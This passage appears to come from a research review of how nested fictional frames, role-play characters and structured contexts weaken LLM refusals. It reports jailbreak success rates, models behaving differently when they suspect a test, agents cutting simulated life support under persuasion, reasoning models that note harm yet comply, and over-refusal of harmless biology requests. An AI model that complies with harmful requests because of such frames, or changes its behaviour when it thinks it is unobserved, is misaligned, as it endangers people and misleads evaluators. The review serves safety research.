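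In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tried to measure how much weight agents give to human life. The agents operated the life support of a simulated lunar habitat. An attacker sent messages trying to persuade them either to switch off the life support or, as a control, to skip a redundant check. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one.

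But that comparison is evidence about how the agents valued life only if they thought the crew were real. Grok 4.7 called its setting a simulation before the attack began in 75% of episodes, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6. In one condition, Grok 4.7 cut life support in all six episodes, and in five of them it had first called the setting a simulation. Grok 4.6 rarely called it one, yet it kept the shutdown in place until the end in all eight comparable episodes. Suspecting a simulation doesn't seem to have made much difference there, although there were few episodes.

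### When a model infers that it is being tested

A model can also create its own frame by concluding that the user is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It could weaken safety, as a game does, because a test harms no one. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, changed the internal activations associated with test awareness in several open reasoning models and found that the effect on safety differed between models.

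Part of the explanation may be that models draw different conclusions about what the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied 55 harmful requests that had often made the reasoning model Qwen3-32B suspect a test. They collected 500 answers to each and used another model to classify the reasoning traces. A trace could show Qwen3-32B suspecting that the user was testing its capability, such as its skill at following instructions, or its safety, meaning whether it would refuse.

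| Inference in the reasoning trace | Answers | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7 |
| Capability test | 2,863 | 42.6 |
| Safety test | 3,008 | 79.8 |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1 |
| Test of unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2 |

With every request weighted equally, the model complied 57.3% of the time after inferring that it was in a capability test and 25.2% after inferring a safety test, a gap of 32.1 percentage points. Zhuang and Aranguri also altered the model's activations to change its test awareness. The gap was 45.5 points when they strengthened that awareness and 23.6 points when they weakened it.

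These are correlations, and a model that is already inclined to refuse may be more likely to suspect a safety test. To check for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took 52 answers, each to a different request, in which the model had not mentioned a test. They replaced a sentence of the reasoning in each answer with one suggesting a test, then had the model continue 50 times.

The refusal rate was 58.7% when a sentence mentioned a test without stating its purpose. Four of the five sentences that described a capability test lowered that rate, by 2.8 to 9.9 points, while the fifth raised it. All six sentences that described a safety test raised it, by 1.7 to 12.0 points, although three of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest gap between a capability sentence and a safety sentence was 21.9 points. The paper's main text and one caption reverse the direction of these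 effects, but its detailed table gives the refusal rates. A smaller replication on another model, OLMo 3, showed the same general pattern.

Qwen3-32B refused more often with every inserted sentence, including those about capability tests, than in its original answers, where it refused 42.3% of the time. So suspecting a capability test did not make it less cautious than suspecting nothing. But all the inserted sentences were about testing, with none on another topic for comparison, so part of the rise may come from interrupting the reasoning.

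Zhuang and Aranguri also tried to remove the inferred frame by cutting the reasoning just before the sentence about a test and letting the model continue. In about two thirds of the continuations, the model made the same kind of inference again, usually within a few sentences. The request itself seems to have prompted the inference.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) removed the suspicion of a test more thoroughly in another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, by fixing the activity of 5,000 neurons linked to statements about being tested. These statements almost disappeared and refusals fell. However, refusals also fell in answers that had never mentioned a test, and the loss of the statements explained only 4% to 10% of the total decrease in refusals. About half of the decrease came from the same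 neurons' direct contribution to refusal. An intervention meant to remove the suspicion of a test can therefore also weaken refusal directly.

### Is an inferred test another layer?

If a customer asks for a story about an usher and the assistant suspects a test, the suspected test is an extra outer frame around the whole conversation, including the story. It does not add to requested depth, because the prompt does not ask for it and the assistant may suspect a test in one answer to that prompt but not in another. Suspecting a test also implies that someone will judge the answer, which is different from understanding that a story's events did not happen.

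It is therefore better to record an inferred test separately than to count it as another level of nesting. If it isn't recorded separately, it could distort a depth curve. Suppose depth had no effect of its own, but more elaborate prompts looked more like safety tests, so that the model suspected one in 10% of answers at depth one and 50% at depth four. With Zhuang and Aranguri's refusal rates of 34.7% for no test and 79.8% for a safety test, refusal would rise from 39.2% to 57.3%, which would look like a recovery caused by depth. If the model suspected capability tests instead, refusal would rise only from 35.5% to 38.7%.

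Reasoning traces could help separate these effects, but only when the model writes down its suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never did so when acting as agents.

None of these experiments varied nesting depth, and a search of arXiv for nested simulations found no experiment that did. The nearest case is one of Habdank's scenarios, in which the attacker sends messages claiming that the habitat is only a rehearsal. For an agent that already suspects it is in a simulation, this is a rehearsal inside a simulation. But Habdank did not test the same messages without the rehearsal claim, so the effect of the second frame is unknown.

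Nesting a second simulation inside the first may have little further effect on a model's caution, because nobody real can be hurt in either one. A model that became less cautious only because its actions had no real consequences should therefore be equally cautious at depth one and depth two. If its caution fell further at depth two, the cause would have to be something else, such as the added instructions or difficulty tracking which world it was in.

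## Differences between model families and generations

A second simulation inside the first might affect one model little and another a good deal. The depth curve depends on three quantities that can each vary between models, so a single curve can't be assumed to hold for all of them.

One is the starting rate R(0), the refusal rate with no frame. Another is the drop caused by the first frame, F = R(0) − R(1). The last is the further drop caused by each added layer, L_k = R(*k* − 1) − R(*k*) for layers two and up, which is negative if refusals return. Together they give the whole curve:

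R(*d*) = R(0) − F − (L_2 + L_3 + … + L_d).

The next table gives invented refusal rates, in per cent, for two model families.

| Nesting depth | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 85 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 58 |
| 3 | 30 | 57 |

Both families' refusal rates fall 25 points at the first frame. Family A's rate then falls another 20 points with each layer, while family B's barely falls. Family A refuses more often than family B at depths zero and one but less often at depths two and three, so a test that stopped at one frame would rank them in the wrong order for deeper prompts. The averages for the two families, 90, 65, 54 and 43.5 at depths zero to three, don't match the pattern in either one.

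There is plenty of evidence that R(0) and F differ between models. There is hardly any on L.

### The starting rate and the first frame

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 81 harmful requests from four public collections. Their 3,312 test cases included a plain version of every request and a version inside one fictional frame for all but three copyright requests. A judge model graded each answer from 0 (complete refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The scores below are average grades as percentages of the maximum.

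| Model | Plain request (%) | One fictional frame (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 35 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 83 | 62 |

GPT-5 and Claude scored the same on plain requests, but the frame raised GPT-5's score by 19 points more than Claude's. Like Li and colleagues' ratings, these scores measure average severity, not how often a model complied.

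The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test. It agreed with manual labels on 91 of 100 sampled responses. Bias in its grading could explain the whole 19-point gap only if it graded Claude's answers, on average, over half a level more leniently than GPT-5's. That seems unlikely, though a smaller bias is possible.

A similar pattern appears among smaller open-weight models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave seven of them 50 plain requests, 50 prompts that assigned the model a role, and 50 that put the request in a hypothetical, fictional or educational setting. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated at least partly harmful.

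| Model | Plain request | Role | Hypothetical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The last four models gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but their rates of harmful answers in a hypothetical setting ranged from 18% to 56%. The difference between Gemma and Llama-3-8B is more than four standard errors. The difference between the two 8B Llama models could easily be due to chance.

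Mistral-7B had the highest rate of harmful answers in a hypothetical setting, but Llama-3.2-3B had the largest increase, at 78 points. Mistral-7B already gave harmful answers to 46% of plain requests, so its rate could rise by at most 54 points. It rose by 48, or 89% of the possible increase, compared with 81% for Llama-3.2-3B. Mistral-7B therefore lost a larger share of its safe behaviour, although its rate rose by fewer points.

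The absolute rates are probably too high. Most of the harmful answers gave only partial help, the judge was a version of Phi-4 (another of the tested models), and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. Niloy and Rahaman do not describe the framed prompts as rewordings of the plain ones, so some of the difference between columns may come from differences in the requests themselves. Comparisons within a column are more reliable because every model received the same prompts.

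Assigning a role and setting up a hypothetical are both single frames, but their average rates across the seven models were 14.0% and 53.4% respectively. F therefore varies with the type of frame, even for one model.

### A narrative frame on 26 models

The broadest comparison of providers is in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, by Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026). They wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories containing harmful material, each with a task for the model to carry out on the story, and tested 26 models from nine providers. Each attempt was a single message.

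Three of the 26 tested models, all open-weight, also served as judges. They labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. People also rated a 5% sample and settled disagreements. The average attack success rate was 71.3%.

| Provider | Models tested | Average success (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 91.2 | 88–94 |
| Meta | 2 | 91.2 | 88–94 |
| Google | 4 | 86.7 | 82–90 |
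| Mistral AI | 3 | 85.0 | 82–89 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 79.9 | 70–90 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 77.8 | 71–85 |
| xAI | 2 | 52.5 | 44–61 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 50.0 | 35–77 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 47.5 | 33–56 |

A model's provider is only a rough guide to its behaviour. OpenAI's five models differ by up to 42 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's average and Qwen's. Two Claude models also differed sharply in how they answered questions about a simulated crime in *VirtualCrime*.

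Model size made little difference to the success rate, which was 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium ones and 66.4% for small ones. Niloy and Rahaman also found no significant correlation between size and overall success, but they tested only seven models and could have missed a moderate correlation.

The ranking of providers also differs between verse and stories. In the team's earlier experiment with harmful requests in verse, OpenAI's models were the most resistant, and the attack succeeded on some of the smaller ones no more than 10% of the time. With the stories, Anthropic's models had the lowest average success rate. Success with the stories also varied by the subject of the request, from 46% for loss of control over AI to 95% for harmful manipulation.

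It is unclear how many story prompts the averages cover. The paper says its table of individual models covers all 40, but it labels the provider and size tables as results for the ten most successful. But averaging the rates for each provider's models gives that provider's reported figure to within about two points, so the tables probably cover the same prompts. If those are the ten most successful, 71.3% overstates how well a typical prompt worked.

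A bigger limitation is that the results include no plain requests. Bisconti and colleagues predicted that their stories would succeed more often than plain requests or ordinary fiction, but they report neither comparison. Qwen's 91% could mean that the story had a large effect, or that the model would have answered many of the requests anyway. The experiment measures harmful compliance at depth one, which depends on both R(0) and F, so it cannot separate the two.

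### When refusal hardly changes

Some models' refusal rates barely change with framing. Starting rates can also differ widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 biology research requests, at three levels of risk, and found overall refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%.

For five of the models, they also varied the system message on 36 of the requests, with five answers to each. Of the four versions, none of them fictional, one had no system message, another gave the model a professional role, a third described the user as a legitimate researcher, and the last told the model to refuse when in doubt. The next table shows the range of refusal rates across all four versions, then across the three without the instruction to refuse. The second range is calculated from the published rates.

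| Model | Range, all four versions (points) | Range, no instruction to refuse (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 86.7 | 0.0 |

Nova Pro's refusal rate varied by 86.7 points across the four versions, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.7, but its entire range comes from the version that instructed it to refuse. Nova Pro never refused under the other three, so across those three it was more stable than Opus. Its large range is evidence that it follows an instruction to be cautious, not that a story would weaken its safety training, because its refusal rate without that instruction was already zero and could not fall further.

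Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused at least 94.4% of the time under every version of the system message, which left little room for an increase. Both Claude models refused every request in the two higher-risk groups under every version. Sonnet 4.6 refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of the harmless requests, which left room for change in either direction.

*DeflectBench* reports similarly stable rates for models that almost always comply. Across its seven framings, none of them fictional, DeepSeek's model wrote a fallacious argument in 97.8% to 100% of cases and Grok in 99.5% to 100%. Claude's rate ranged from 15.4% to 99.2%, and GPT's from 0.8% to 99.9%. A flat depth curve could therefore mean that a model resists at every depth or that it complies even without a fictional frame.

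Weidener and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may also be stable because a filter outside the model makes many of the decisions. In the system-message test, Anthropic's interface returned most of these models' refusals marked as filtered, and the judges never saw them. In the main test, 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals had the same reason code, for safety policy. A filter that reacts to the biological subject and ignores the instructions around it would produce this pattern.

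The evidence fits that explanation but does not establish it, because a model can also learn to give a standard refusal. Weidener and colleagues say that finding the cause would require results that distinguish between the parts of the system. One way to do this is to use stop reasons and error codes, as Jordan does.

If a filter does make many of the decisions, a depth curve could change whenever the provider adjusts the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update to a safeguard that switches the user to a less capable model after some biology queries. The update cut these switches by about 85%. Tests run before and after it could give different refusal rates for "Fable 5" even if the model itself had not changed. Some of the answers would also come from the less capable model.

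### Models that refine a whole answer

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over repeated passes. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this process makes many existing jailbreaks less effective. Sometimes an early pass produced a compliant opening, which later passes replaced with a refusal.

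The protection largely failed when the request was placed inside a larger structured text for the model to complete. The paper calls this context nesting, but each request has only one container, usually not a story, so the nesting depth is at most one. The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests, as scored by an automated evaluator.

| Model | Plain request (%) | PAIR (%) | One structured context (%) |
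|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 15 | 18 | 86 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 10 | 16 | 87 |
| Dream | 0 | 8 | 33 |

On LLaDA, PAIR, the attack that rewrites a request over several rounds, barely improved on the plain request, while a single context raised attack success by 71 points. Dream generates text by the same general method but was much less affected, so the method alone does not determine the size of the effect. In a small manual test of Google's Gemini Diffusion, the context produced unsafe answers to five of ten requests.

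He et al. also tested Ding et al.'s method, which rewords a request and places it in a context. On LLaDA, the full method succeeded 63% of the time, while rewording alone succeeded only 9% of the time. Ding et al. had also found that rewording alone had little effect on models that write from left to right.

To explain the protection, He and colleagues define a safety distance D, the probability that the answer at a given stage is not safe. They assume that each pass multiplies D by some factor α below 1. If α were 0.95 on each of 32 passes, D would shrink to about 19% of its starting value. With the structured context, the product of the measured factors stayed close to 1, and they suggest that this context avoids the stepwise reduction.

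This analysis describes the failure more than it explains it. The paper estimates each factor as the distance D after a pass divided by D before it, so multiplying the factors cancels everything except the last distance divided by the first. The paper also counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals. A product close to 1 therefore means that refusal phrases were about as rare at the end as at the start, which was already likely given the high success rate.

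None of this shows how diffusion models respond to deeper nesting. The main tests limited answers to 128 tokens, which is barely enough for the opening of a story with several layers.

### Newer versions

Newer model generations don't consistently resist fictional frames better than older ones, and some of the measured changes come from the scoring. When Niloy and Rahaman used a list of refusal phrases, overall attack success appeared to rise from 16.8% on Llama-3-8B to 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. When they used a judge model, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The list matched only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the newer model's 102 supposed successes were refusals with curly ones.

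Other changes affect only the starting refusal rate. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about 33% of the harmless biology requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. All three refused every request in the highest-risk group. In the middle group, refusals rose from 91.5% to 96.2%, so most of the increase was in refusals of harmless requests.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closer to testing frames on recent models. An attacker model rewrote 7,826 harmful requests using persuasion, including role-play, hypotheticals and appeals to authority. It had one attempt at each request and no feedback. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models found the answer harmful. The success rate was 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

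Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase from Fable 5. The persuasion figure also combines fictional and non-fictional prompts. Franco tested two models with a separate set of fixed templates, some of which used role-play, and these succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts on each model. Resistance to familiar role-play prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to newly written ones.

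The developers' own results are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes Astra as significantly more robust over longer interactions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. None of these tests isolated the effect of fiction or varied the number of fictional frames.

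Models differ in their starting rates and in how far those rates drop at the first frame, so no single depth curve fits them all. Later layers could still affect models in a similar way, but searches of system cards and independent tests found no published depth curve for any model released in late 2026. The fullest available curve comes from Pu and colleagues' sweep of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. Li and colleagues' smaller sweep gave differently shaped curves for three other 2023 models, probably from only five requests each.

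## Reasoning models: recognising the harm and answering anyway

The models in Li and colleagues' and Pu and colleagues' layer sweeps answered straight away. A reasoning model has a chance to notice what a nested story is asking for before it answers. If the cinema's assistant were a reasoning model, its reasoning trace might point out that the lighthouse keeper is about to give away the ending of a real film. The hope is that:

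1. A reasoning model can work through the layers of a nested prompt and find the request inside.
2. If the request is harmful, the model will recognise the harm.
3. Once it has recognised the harm, it will refuse.
4. So a reasoning model will refuse harmful requests however deeply they are nested.

If nested stories still draw harmful answers from reasoning models, at least one of the first three claims must be false.

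### Two tests of five-layer stories

Two teams tested DeepInception's five-layer prompts on reasoning models and seem to disagree about how well they work. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that existing jailbreaks, including this one, largely fail against reasoning models, but argues that the answers that do get through can be more detailed and therefore more dangerous. *HAUNTATTACK* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the five-layer prompts stayed effective on reasoning models when many other older attacks had weakened.

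Both teams took their harmful requests from AdvBench but counted success differently. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate each answer from 0 to 10 and counted a 6 or above. Lu and colleagues also report how often each model responded instead of refusing.

| Model | Responded, Lu and colleagues (%) | Rated 5 out of 5, Lu and colleagues (%) | Rated at least 6 out of 10, Ma and colleagues (%) |
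|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.0 | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9 | 32.4 | 81.7 |

"Largely fail" overstates Lu and colleagues' own results. The three models responded to most of the nested prompts, and between 27% and 50% of all their answers received the highest possible rating.

The two papers report nearly the same rate for o1, although one tested o1-preview and the other o1-pro. Their rates differ most for DeepSeek-R1, and the stricter threshold explains only part of that gap. Even if every response from R1 had counted as a success, Lu and colleagues' rate would have been 61.9%, still 20 points below Ma and colleagues' rate. Both teams used the January 2025 release, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the exact prompts, the sampling settings or the way each team identified refusals.

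The five-layer prompts that Ma and colleagues call "effective" worked much better on open-weight models than on proprietary ones. Their success rate averaged 57.7% across the eleven reasoning models tested, but 78% on the seven open-weight models and 22% on the four proprietary ones. On OpenAI's o3-mini it was 1.0%. A simple rewording of the request with no story, which is an attack at depth zero, did about as well overall, averaging 56.3%, and better on the proprietary models, averaging 37%.

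The two papers' results conflict less than the descriptions of those results. In both papers, some reasoning models often give harmful answers to five-layer stories, while others do so much less often.

### What reasoning changes in the answers

Lu and colleagues also tested a similar non-reasoning model for each reasoning model. The next table gives their results for the five-layer prompts. The last column gives a strict version of the on-target rate, calculated by dividing the share of answers with the top rating by the share of prompts that got a response.

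| Model | Reasoning? | Responded (%) | Rated 5 out of 5 (%) | Estimated on-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Yes | 59.2 | 27.0 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | No | 69.4 | 59.1 | 0.85 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 92.0 | 50.0 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 94.0 | 82.0 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 61.9 | 32.4 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 64.0 | 38.0 | 0.59 |

The reasoning models refused slightly more often, but they differed more in what they wrote when they responded. QwQ-32B responded to almost as many prompts as Qwen2.5-32B, yet far fewer of its answers received the top rating. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than reasoning, so reasoning may not be the cause. Ma and colleagues found smaller differences with their more lenient threshold: 81.7% for R1 against 83.5% for V3, and 31.0% for o1-pro against 35.6% for GPT-4o.

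These figures don't support the idea that reasoning models give more harmful answers when a nested-story attack succeeds. Lu and colleagues' evidence for it apparently comes from their own attack, which develops a single story over several messages. The nesting depth is therefore one, and the extra messages may contribute to the effect.

For that comparison, judges chose the more harmful and specific answer in each pair. Human volunteers chose o1's answers over GPT-4o's by a ratio of 1.73 to 1, but QwQ's over Qwen2.5's by only 1.06 to 1. A separate scoring model rated o1's answers as safer than GPT-4o's over nine times as often as the reverse. The added detail may be real for o1 but is doubtful for QwQ.

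Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of the two effects. In simplified form, expected harm is

H = V × S,

where V is the share of the content a model is willing to write that people would consider dangerous, and S is the average severity of that dangerous content, which rises with detail. They argue that reasoning lowers V and raises S.

The fall in V follows almost directly from their assumption that the dangerous share of what reasoning rules out is higher than V. Suppose a model is willing to write 100 things, 20 of them dangerous, so V is 0.20. If reasoning rules out ten of them and five of those are dangerous, 15 of the remaining 90 are dangerous and V falls to 0.17. This describes how reasoning could help, but it gives no independent reason to think that it does. It also leaves open whether the fall in V outweighs the rise in S.

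### Is a nested story a reasoning task?

Ma and colleagues suggest that five-layer stories work on reasoning models because they resemble multi-step reasoning tasks. The model has to invent characters, build one scene inside another and combine what happens in each. If this is right, the ability to follow the layers is part of the problem, because a model that has it will also be good at completing the task.

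The suggestion comes from reading the prompts, and the paper's results give it little support. The same prompts succeeded an average of 55.2% of the time on six models without reasoning, close to the 57.7% for the eleven reasoning models. Among four models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the prompts succeeded less often on models that were better at mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics score (%) | Success of five-layer prompts (%) |
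|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.9 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 81.7 |

Four related models are too few to establish a trend, and R1 is much larger than the others. But if strong reasoning made nested stories more effective, the values in the last column should rise.

Safety training cut the success rate of the five-layer prompts from 91.6% on the 8B model to zero on a version retrained to refuse harmful requests. Its developers designed it to keep its reasoning ability, so the story's structure evidently doesn't force a reasoning model to comply. Ma and colleagues do not report whether the retrained model would still write a harmless nested story.

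Finding the task inside a story is separate from deciding whether to do it. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, tested this with harmless problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They placed each problem in a short scene in which a child asks a grandparent for help, and varied the maximum length of the reasoning trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the loss in percentage points.

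| Model | Reasoning limit (tokens) | Plain problem | Inside the scene | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 20.83 | 14.16 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 24.58 | 15.42 | 9.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 31.67 | 19.16 | 12.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 31.66 | 28.75 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,048 | 40.00 | 31.66 | 8.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 | 49.16 | 32.91 | 16.25 |

The scene that Wu and colleagues call "nesting" is a single frame, and the growing loss they call "alignment collapse" is in mathematical accuracy rather than safety. The test included no harmful requests.

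The models also still benefited from reasoning inside the scene, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 14.16% to 19.16%. The scene lowered accuracy by more points at the longest setting partly because the plain score was higher there. Qwen3-8B's loss grew from 6.67 to 12.51 points, but AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so the increase is less than two problems per run. As a share of the plain score, its loss grew only from 32% to 40%, while Qwen3-14B's grew from 9% to 33%.

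Even one frame can make a task harder, and more reasoning does not remove the added difficulty. Madhusudan and colleagues found that reasoning helped with deeply nested sentences, but You and colleagues found that even GPT-6 Sol had trouble with four layers of belief. The first premise is therefore more plausible at depth one or two than at depth five. However, none of these studies tested whether a reasoning model can find a harmful request inside a nested story.

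### Heroes, villains and the excuse of staying in character

The second and third premises concern what happens after the model has found the request. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MD-Trace, to test whether a model that recognises harm in a role-play request complies anyway. The name refers to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people justify harmful acts to themselves.

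The benchmark has 80 well-known characters, 20 at each of four moral levels. The levels are paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as Voldemort. Qin and colleagues matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited it, making 400 cases. They rewrote each task as a scene for that character and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. In a sample of 200, its verdicts on success agreed closely with human ones.

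The next table gives success rates for the four models with visible reasoning traces and for Llama-3.1-70B, which has no separate reasoning stage. The tasks already contained some persuasion, so the first column of figures does not quite show the success rates for plain requests.

| Model | No character (%) | Paragon (%) | Flawed but good (%) | Egoist (%) | Villain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
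| Qwen3-32B | 57.9 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 14.0 | 27.3 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7 | 18.5 | 35.4 | 76.1 | 57.4 |

All five models were safer when playing a paragon than when playing no character, and less safe when playing an egoist. On every model except GPT-OSS-20B, most of the drop in safety came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Llama shows the same drop without a reasoning trace, so the effect does not require one.

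Different characters received different tasks, which could have exaggerated the contrast. Qin and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-32B. Without a character, the paragons' tasks and the villains' tasks both succeeded 60.0% of the time. With the characters added, the rates were 16.0% for paragons and 86.9% for villains. When the researchers swapped the two sets of tasks, paragons were still much safer than villains.

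They also measured the effects of the character and the scene separately. On Qwen3-32B, adding a villain without a scene raised the success rate from 57.9% to 89.9%, and rewriting the task as a scene then lowered it to 86.0%. On DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the scene raised the rate further, from 74.7% to 83.8%. The scene is not a second nested layer, but the comparison shows that adding more fiction to a frame need not reduce safety much further.

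All the character columns in the table are at depth one, so on Qwen3-32B the choice of character changed the success rate by 70 percentage points with no change in depth. If an experimenter put a hero in the outer story and a villain in the inner one, the villain could cause a drop in safety that looked like an effect of the second layer. If the order were reversed, safety could appear to recover.

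Another judge prompt checked each reasoning trace for a statement that the request was harmful and recorded which justifications the trace contained. Qin and colleagues adapt Bandura's term "moral justification" to mean the argument that the model must comply to stay faithful to its character. The next table covers the villain scenes.

| Model | Harm noted (%) | "Must stay in character" (%) | "Only fiction" (%) | Attack success (%) |
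|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 8.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1 | 93.9 | 3.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9 | 17.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The second premise does not always hold. Although the task was always harmful, between 7% and 46% of the traces contained no mention of the harm. In some of these cases, the models may have recognised the harm without writing it down.

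The table doesn't say how often a model noted the harm and then complied, but it does set a minimum. If 66.0% of Qwen3-32B's traces noted the harm and 86.0% of the attacks succeeded, the overlap must be at least

66.0 + 86.0 − 100 = 52.0%.

Qwen3-32B therefore noted the harm and complied anyway in at least half of the villain scenes. The minimum is about 47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28% for Qwen3-8B. This is strong evidence against the third premise for these models.

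The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the paper's headline figures. According to its introduction, the traces in 92% of successful villain attacks identified the harm and then contained the staying-in-character argument. But if only 66.0% of Qwen3-32B's traces noted the harm and 86.0% of attacks succeeded, at most 77% of the successful attacks could have had traces that noted it. The 92% looks more like the share of all Qwen3-32B's traces that contained the argument, whether or not they mentioned the harm.

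GPT-OSS-20B behaved as the third premise predicts. It noted the harm in 92.9% of villain scenes and almost never complied. It also scored low on staying in character, so it may have been refusing the role-play as a whole.

The justifications also bear on why fictional framing leads models to comply. The duty to play the part appeared far more often in the traces than the argument that a story harms nobody, which appeared in no more than 8.1% of them. This fits the idea that the instruction to write the fiction competes with the training to refuse. A second fictional layer could add another part to play, even though it would not make the events any more fictional.

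A trace might still be an account the model produces alongside a decision it has already made. Qin and colleagues had a judge predict from the trace alone whether the model would comply, and the judge was right 93.5% of the time. The trace therefore contains a good deal of information about the decision, but this result doesn't establish that the written argument caused the decision.

### Overriding a first judgement

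Models can also reason their way out of a correct judgement when they aren't playing a character. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests. They divided each reasoning trace into three stages: noticing the risk, analysing it and choosing a response. They used the term "self-jailbreak" for cases where a model noticed the risk but later overrode that judgement and gave an unsafe answer.

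In the main analysis, self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers, and for 93.7% on DeepSeek-R1. Failure to notice the harm explained only a small part. Across five models, 57% to 59% of the self-jailbreaks treated a warning as enough to make the answer acceptable. Another 37% to 41% reinterpreted the user's intention as harmless, for example by treating the request as educational. The remaining few involved confusion over the prompt's logic.

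The 93.7% is a share of failures, so it does not mean that R1 usually answers after noticing harm. For example, a model might recognise 95 of 100 harmful requests, refusing 80 of them and answering 15. If it also gives a harmful answer to one of the five requests it did not recognise, self-jailbreak accounts for 15 of its 16 failures, or 94%, even though the model refused 84% of the requests it recognised as harmful. The study shows that recognition does not guarantee refusal, but recognition could still make refusal much more likely.

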